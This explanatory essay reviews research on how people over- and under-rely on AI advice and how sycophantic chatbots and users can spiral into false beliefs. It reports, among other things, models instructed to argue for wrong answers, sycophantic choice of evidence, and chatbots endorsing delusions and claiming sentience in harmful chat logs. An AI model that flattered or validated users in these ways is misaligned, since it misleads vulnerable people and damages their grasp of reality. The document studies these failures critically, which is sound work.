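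Models do better when their task is to conduct an interview. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five models played the doctor and could ask up to 20 rounds of questions before giving a diagnosis. With a cooperative simulated patient, they diagnosed between 69% and 91% of cases correctly, though the researchers had first removed the cases that no model could solve. Accuracy did not change significantly when the patient gave rambling or incoherent answers.

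Accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points when patients withheld facts and 22.4 when they invented symptoms. The models that asked the most questions missed less when patients withheld facts, but extra questions didn't help with invented symptoms. A false symptom can point towards the wrong disease, and the model has no examination or blood test to check it against. Incomplete information is therefore easier for a developer to fix than invented symptoms, provided the model asks and the person stays to answer.

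### Experts can lose the answer too

Trained professionals also get little or no benefit from good systems, so the public's lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain these losses. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse in both cases than the AI alone. The AI read the X-rays directly, so nobody had to describe symptoms to it, and the loss must have come mainly from how the radiologists used its output. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone again did better.

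Both results fit underreliance, because the people would have scored higher on average by accepting everything the system said. They don't show that a doctor should accept everything it says, since a system with a high average score can still make a few dangerous mistakes that the doctor would have caught.

Other trials have found large benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. The difference was greatest for a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3% diagnosed it correctly, while none of the others did.

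The students' training may have helped them describe a case fully and recognise a good suggestion. The choice of diseases probably also mattered. Bean and colleagues used mostly common conditions, which people can look up or may already know about. They warn that rarer ones might give different results. When nobody in the control group can name the disease, a model that loses much of its accuracy in conversation can still leave its users far better off.

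## When do people accept wrong answers from an AI?

If the café owner's chatbot misses clause 14 and answers that the lease allows cancellation, no harm follows until the owner believes the answer and sends the notice. On the interaction view, the owner's trust turns the model's error into a human one. If so, people should follow an assistant more often when they trust it and less often once they know it has been wrong. Experiments only partly support this prediction. People sometimes follow an assistant they rate as unreliable, and a plausible argument can sway them more than the assistant's reputation does.

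### Five conversations with one assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how much to rely on an AI. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were tricky, and the students got only 49% right.

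Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was really GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

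The 128 students in the second experiment never saw the correct answers. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student felt very unsure of. The third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always had to argue for a wrong answer. This time the researchers randomly chose which students saw the correct answers. The table gives the share of students who ended up with the assistant's answer after the fifth conversation.

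| Student's first answer to the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students relied much more on an assistant that had been right, but only if they saw the correct answers. The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad assistant. But four false arguments in a row did not reduce the bad assistant's influence.

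The rates for unsure students are less alarming than they look. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a source that seems knowledgeable. The rate in the last row of the table is more worrying, because those students started with the right answer and were 95% confident on average.

Even without feedback, students could often resist a false argument. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an assistant that was always right persuaded students 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 53% for one that was always wrong. But resisting didn't make them warier in the fifth conversation. Similarly, a café owner who catches a chatbot misreading one clause may still believe what it says about the next.

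Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see mistakes. Their third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. Students who knew the assistant had been right accepted a wrong answer from it 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same assistant but no feedback.

That growth matters for Bainbridge's irony, the worry that people stop checking a machine as it improves. In the first experiment, unsure students who had started with the right answer accepted the wrong one 71% of the time from an assistant that had been right half the time, and 96% of the time from one that had always been right. If those rates held generally, cutting a model's errors from 50% of questions to 10% would reduce the wrong answers people accept from about 36% of questions (0.5 × 0.71) to about 10% (0.1 × 0.96). The better model would still lead to far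 fewer accepted errors because acceptance was already so high that it had little room to rise. The calculation is rough, since the two acceptance rates come from only 21 and 24 students.

### Trust, or a good argument?

About half the students in the third experiment had no conversation with the model and read only a single line in which "the LLM Assistant" named the correct answer. Without feedback, students changed only 16% to 19% of their answers after reading this line, compared with 38% to 48% after a conversation. If people deferred to an AI just because it was an AI, the line should have been almost as effective as a conversation. Most of the persuasion came from what the model wrote to defend its answer.

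Students could also distrust an assistant and still follow it. In the first experiment, they rated the assistant that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, then accepted its answer 61% of the time. Because each question had only two choices, they could have done very well by choosing the opposite of what it said. The model's arguments apparently persuaded them even though they had noticed its poor track record.

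The odds that a student would end up agreeing with the model were about 1.5 times as high in conversations where it flattered them. The link also appeared when the researchers looked only at the model's opening message, which suggests that the model wasn't just flattering students who already agreed with it. Showing that flattery causes agreement would still require an experiment that assigns flattery at random.

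In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers afterwards. By the end, people agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%, including conversations that began in agreement. In first conversations that began in disagreement, people accepted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 50% of the time.

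By the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore gave more weight to an AI's record than to a person's, whether that record was good or bad.

This result does not show a general preference for machines over people, because the human advisers were amateurs, and an expert such as a physics teacher would probably have been more convincing. The researchers assigned each adviser a side, and about half the time the advisers had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

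### From persuasion to ordinary mistakes

The study is a poor model of ordinary AI mistakes, such as misreading a lease, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had instructions to defend wrong answers. They openly abandoned a false position in only 8% of the conversations where they had to defend one. The sycophancy experiments found that an ordinary assistant often gives way when a user objects, so a user who is sure of the right answer may only need to say so. On the other hand, the researchers warned students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, so everyday users may be less careful. The students also earned nothing extra for a right answer.

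Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles across three experiments. Many could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had led them to a wrong answer.

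Time pressure, payment for right answers and feedback on each puzzle all changed how well people did, but a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy in every experiment. This seems to conflict with the large effect of feedback that Jones and colleagues found. The results may differ because their worst assistant was wrong every time, so people who knew this could discount everything it wrote. When errors are scattered among good answers, people can learn from feedback on past puzzles how often the chatbot fails, but not whether its current answer is wrong.

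According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time. This is compatible with a loss of only 15 points, because people could ignore the chatbot altogether and some who accepted a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The acceptance rate can therefore make the harm look greater than it was.

Shaw and Nave explain people's acceptance of wrong answers as "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but stays in charge of the problem, as when using a calculator for a sum. Their evidence is that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. But this would also happen if people read the chatbot's reasoning carefully and found it convincing. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking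 less, or who scored lower on fluid intelligence, followed the chatbot more, which is consistent with surrender but doesn't prove it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. Nearly all the studies they review measure reliance, and few measure scepticism directly. Researchers therefore often know that people used a wrong answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

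Computer logs can show some of what people do before they accept a wrong answer. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. People whose work contained more of these errors tended to skip the task description and paste in whole sections of text. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted the error anyway. "Surrender" describes the first group fairly well, but people in the second group were suspicious and checked with the same chatbot that had given them the error.

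### When an explanation makes things worse

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used mistakes an AI had actually made in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image-recognition model gave its verdict on each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

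Some participants saw only the verdict and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures. On average, help from the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
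|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Whether explained advice helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of cases it gets right, the average change with a written explanation is

13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)

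With the AI right in ten of twelve cases, average accuracy rises by about 7.7 points. If the effects stayed the same size, the gain would disappear at an AI accuracy of 61%. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole harms a patient far more than the reverse.

GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit verdicts the other model had already reached. When that model misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Some harmless moles are also uneven, but a reader without medical training might not know that, and would then have a reason to believe the verdict but no way to check it.

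### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin condition from a photograph. The AI's correct suggestions helped them a lot, and its wrong ones barely changed their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, says the doctors' expertise protected them. Lead author Orson Xu explains that doctors can test an explanation against what they know, but for less experienced users it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

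That is plausible, but the doctors' result is weaker evidence than it seems. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another from the AI would have followed bad advice without lowering accuracy.

The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. This comparison is fairer but has a similar flaw. The researchers classed people as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. A student who ignored a wrong suggestion and then made a different mistake would still count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects how much people know.

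The doctors were also less independent when they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, with the deferential share 19 percentage points higher. Across all the displays, though, diagnosing first made no clear difference to their final accuracy.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who rated themselves more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Few students claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about real experts. Confidence in a particular answer mattered more. The researchers estimate that people who had the right answer and were 50% confident in it gave it up 82% of the time when the model disagreed, compared with 60% for people who were 90% confident.

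Confidence had less effect on people who were wrong. Even when they were 90% confident, the model persuaded them of the right answer about 77% of the time. A persuasive model therefore corrected confident people somewhat more easily than it misled them. But the students couldn't rely on their own confidence, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Do readers notice a bad step?

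A chain of thought should help people catch errors because it gives them something to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the chains of thought by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

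| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step, because nothing on the page looked wrong. The café owner has the same difficulty with an answer that explains clause 9 accurately but never mentions clause 14. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, so not every miss was careless. But everyone in the study was asked directly about errors, and someone who just wants to know whether the lease allows cancellation might notice even fewer missing steps.

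People who missed the error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 from people who had read flawless reasoning. Those who noticed an error rated it 1.99. In general, people who agreed with the verdict also trusted the model more and reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, or noticing an error may have made people less likely to agree, and the study doesn't show which. Moral verdicts also leave more room for personal opinion than a lease does.

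The researchers also varied how certain the wording sounded. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% when it used words like "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. However, these percentages appear to include chains of reasoning with no errors, since people reported errors in an average of 58% of cases across the three kinds of planted error. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Tone did not measurably change how much people said they trusted the model.

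### Longer answers and stated doubt

*Critical or Compliant?* tested whether people notice errors in reasoning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people judged the answers instead, and their confidence tracked accuracy less well than the model's confidence did. The study calls this difference the calibration gap. It also describes a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

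A general adjustment of trust can close only the first gap. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user is 80% confident in every answer. The user's confidence matches the model's accuracy, but it doesn't help the user tell which fifth of the answers to reject. Lowering it to 60% for every answer wouldn't help with this either.

In the main experiments, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may have overestimated the models partly because they expected the usual mix of easy and hard questions. That would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

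In a second set of tests, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate, and uncertain wording made people less confident. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

Expressing doubt is useful when a model expresses more of it about answers that are more likely to be wrong. A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, and Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. Hedging every sentence would be no more helpful. To vary its doubt appropriately, a model needs a usable estimate of its own reliability. Researchers using probes have found such estimates in several open models, but the estimates are imperfect, and the models often don't express them in words.

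Length may also have contributed to GPT-5's success against human advisers, whose messages were much shorter. Jones and colleagues found no consistent link between persuasion and the number of messages in a conversation, but that is a different measure from the length of an explanation. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested fluency on its own. Written explanations and heat maps differ in how much information they give as well as how well they read, and so do conversations and one-line hints.

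### When people trust AI too little

Other research has found that people also reject correct or useful advice. In studies of algorithm aversion, people abandoned fairly simple forecasting tools after seeing them make small mistakes, and judged them more harshly than human advisers who also made mistakes. Medical users who dropped a chatbot's correct suggestions also became less accurate, though they may not have dropped them out of distrust.

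In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bids, which measured reliance, averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

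People bid less when the AI made more errors, but the amounts suggest that they undervalued the better AI and gave too little weight to its record. If its success rate stayed the same, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents over that range, compared with a 20-cent fall in value. Some of the underbidding may be reasonable, since participants had to write their own prompts and might have disliked the risk of losing money.

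People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more.

These results fit with the evidence of overreliance because people could see the AI's errors. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw every failure and a summary of the error rate before they bid, and algorithm aversion also begins with a visible mistake. People accept wrong answers most readily when they are unsure of their own answer, the AI gives plausible reasons and nothing reveals the error. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, people accepted from 21% to 96% of wrong answers depending on such conditions, so no single figure for overreliance can describe how people treat AI in general.

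GPT-5's results show some of both patterns. It lost far more influence after a mixed record than human advisers did, which resembles algorithm aversion. But it still persuaded slightly more people after being wrong half the time than human advisers did after being right every time.

### Whose error is it?

Accepting a wrong answer is the user's failure only if the user could reasonably have caught the mistake. In Xu and colleagues' study, people who believed what the AI told them about a mole had little way to check it.

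Courts and tribunals have made a similar distinction between people who could rely on an AI's answer and people who should have checked it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also punished lawyers, whose job includes checking that a case exists, for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented.

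## Can user and model drive each other into a false belief?

Accepting one wrong answer does limited damage if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation, a user may mention a vague suspicion, the model may encourage it, and the user may then state it more firmly, which gives a sycophantic model more to agree with. This feedback loop is the strongest form of the interaction view, because the user and model can end up far from the truth even if every step is small.

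Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) start from cases like these and ask whether only a careless thinker could develop such beliefs.

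### Twelve confirmations

They simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says they are safe the other 30%.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as two news headlines.
3. The bot chooses what to report. An impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
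4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence.

Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. A worrying headline is therefore 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous as in one where they are safe, so each one changes her odds that they are dangerous by the same factor:

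new odds = old odds × 1.5

A reassuring headline divides the odds by 1.5, so only the net number of confirmations matters. A user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous is 60% sure after one net confirmation and 77% sure after three. After twelve, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, so she is 99.2% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user reaches 99% confidence in the false view, since someone that certain might cancel a vaccination.

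They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy, from never to always. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever getting twelve net confirmations of the false view would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a bot that always flattered, half the users became certain of the falsehood and half became certain of the truth, depending on which view they happened to express first. Flattery in just 10% of replies raised the rate of catastrophic spirals clearly above the impartial bot's.

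Some of that harm could come from made-up evidence alone. To check, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said. This bot also misled some users, but at every rate of invention it did so less often than the sycophantic bot. The loop accounts for the difference, because random errors don't depend on what the user believes and so don't get more one-sided as she becomes more convinced.

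### When every statement is true

To test whether making the bot truthful would solve the problem, Chandra and colleagues studied a sycophantic bot that could report only true facts but could choose which of the two it had found to report. This bot caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the one that made things up, but the rate still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was already clear when the bot flattered in 10% of its replies.

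The model's own numbers explain why. An impartial bot reports a worrying headline 40% of the time. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, a bot that always flatters will report a worrying headline whenever it has at least one, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it reports a worrying headline only when both are worrying, which happens (2/5)² = 16% of the time. Let *q* be her probability that vaccines are dangerous. The chance that the next message supports that view is

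0.64 × *q* + 0.16 × (1 − *q*)

This passes 50% when *q* is about 71%. Above that point, the next message is more likely to strengthen her mistake than to weaken it, while below it the messages tend to pull her back towards the truth. Three worrying headlines at the start of the conversation are enough to push *q* above that point.

The conversation contains no false statement, and the user applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. This case supports the interaction view better than a hallucination does, because the failure lies in how the bot's choice of facts depends on the user's opinions, not in any single message.

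The spiral doesn't meet the definition of an internal failure, since it depends on the user expressing opinions. But the rule for choosing facts is a property of the model, so developers could prevent the spiral without changing the user, by training a model whose choice of evidence doesn't depend on what she hopes to hear. Chandra and colleagues similarly recommend that developers tackle sycophancy directly as well as reduce hallucination.

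The user also makes a mistake in assuming that the bot picks its facts at random. Her arithmetic is perfect, but this assumption makes "ideal Bayesian" a generous description of her.

The more demanding test used an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot works and estimates from the conversation how often this one flatters. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer for her. They were still more common than with an impartial bot when the bot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, but they became less common at higher rates of flattery because she noticed it and stopped trusting the bot. When the bot could only select true facts, spirals kept becoming more common as sycophancy increased. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selectively presented facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

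The size of this effect is limited, because someone who understands her source should be wrong about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. An informed user who starts undecided can therefore reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of flattery she thought equally likely. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter when a billion people use a product. Real users may also do worse than this ideal user. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

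The simulation shows that such a loop is possible without bad reasoning, but it can't show how common it is. The simulated user hears only from the bot, while most people also have friends, doctors and search engines. Chandra and colleagues also cite a real-world sycophancy rate of 50% to 70%, but this comes from SycEval, which measures how models respond to scripted objections, not how often they select evidence to please someone.

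### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. They adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

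Many people first guess that the numbers go up by two. The example 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow, but 2-8-14 can because it fits only the real rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess, users get no closer to the truth on average, even though each becomes more certain.

They randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose examples in different ways:

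| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically but not told which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. People did badly because they saw too few examples that conflicted with their guesses, and praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

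Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they knew something was wrong with their guess. Users of the ordinary chatbot were usually wrong and slightly more confident than when they began.

In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. If mostly frustrated people left, those who stayed may have been better at the puzzle, but this can't explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. If those who left had lost no confidence, the average drop would still have been about 48 points.

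Some of the comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. The difference between contradicting examples (14.1%) and confirming examples (8.4%) could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths did not plan in advance to compare random examples with the ordinary chatbot, although chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The experiment is good evidence that people become overconfident when a chatbot's evidence follows their beliefs, because the researchers controlled how the chatbot chose that evidence. But the typical session took about five minutes, nothing important was at stake, and a rise of 5.4 points is much less than a delusion. The ordinary chatbot may also have chosen confirming examples because it treated a guess as a request to test that guess, which requires no tendency to flatter. Wason found in 1960 that people working on their own also mostly proposed examples that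 fitted their hypothesis.

### How a small bias grows

A loop can also run through a model's training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people a series of twelve-face groups, each for half a second, and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

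The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias toward "sad", it reproduced the 3%. It classified every group as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. Because the random labels contained no other pattern to learn, the best strategy was to always give the slightly more common answer.

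New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The researchers repeated this with answers from other people, who had first seen the original participants' answers. In two more versions, the researchers lied about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
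|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 55.3% | 17% |
| Other people | AI | 54.6% | 32% |
| Other people | Another person | No clear rise | 11% |

The figures in the third column come from people's first answers, before they saw anyone else's answer to that group of faces, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying. Both the AI's greater bias and the label "AI" contributed. The label had an especially large effect on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement.

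People were also poor judges of how much a biased system affected them. In a second experiment, they estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, with help from an accurate, a biased or a noisy algorithm. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates about as much as the biased one distorted them, so the same kind of learning can help when the system is right. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had.

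In a third experiment, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants looked at some of these pictures and then chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the pictures. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

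Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it, in which bias passed from one group of people to an AI and then to a second group. They didn't retrain the AI on the second group's answers to see if the bias grew again, and the AI's answers didn't depend on the participant's own opinion, whereas a chatbot's might. The study is therefore better evidence for each step in the loop than for bias that keeps growing. It also suggests that people and the AI share responsibility, since the bias came from people, the network made it about five times as large, and other people learned it.

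### Who influences whom in delusional chats?

Researchers can't ethically use these methods to study serious delusions, because they would have to try to cause them, but they can study conversations that have already gone wrong. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

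A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One user began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

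The logs contain patterns that look like mutual encouragement. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Such messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached to the chatbot would also have been more likely to write romantic messages and to keep talking.

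Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, so they had no ordinary conversations to compare with. Chatbots might flatter users just as often in those conversations. The study describes how delusional spirals unfolded but can't identify how they differed from ordinary conversations.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 such users to estimate how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly the effect faded. They measured influence in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

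| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average across the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user very strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's effect on itself was by far the largest, roughly tripling the odds that it would send another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

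A model continues from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so it may stick to a false story because it has already told it. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary tasks, where models relied on their own premature answers even after they received new information. This complicates the popular explanation that chatbots cause delusions by flattering people. Even if a user's message started the loop, the model's reliance on its own replies may help sustain it.

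Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots affected users at all by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model. The reduced model, in which influence runs only from user to chatbot, fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence for influence in both directions, but with 390,000 messages even a weak effect would be easy to detect.

Mehta and colleagues also acknowledge that their finding doesn't prove cause. They could show only that delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict delusional messages from the user. Something outside the logs, such as a sleepless week or a worsening illness, could have affected the user's messages for hours at a time, and those messages could have affected the chatbot's replies. The same problem applies to the chatbot's influence on itself, because a conversation that stays on one delusional topic will produce a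 run of similar replies.

### How often does it happen?

Reports from people who sought out a support group don't show how common the problem is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, sampled 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information.

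About 0.076% of conversations were severe. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones. In 0.048% of conversations, the user also showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Some users confronted people or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

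Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Claude usually validated what users already believed, and rarely fabricated claims outright. Users then asked for more validation and built on it. Most of these conversations escalated. In some, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them and went on to describe elaborate plots, while Claude called ordinary technical glitches proof. This is close to the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but it occurred in everyday use of a commercial product.

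In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with more potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Developers are therefore unlikely to detect this failure from user ratings, and training on those ratings could make it worse.

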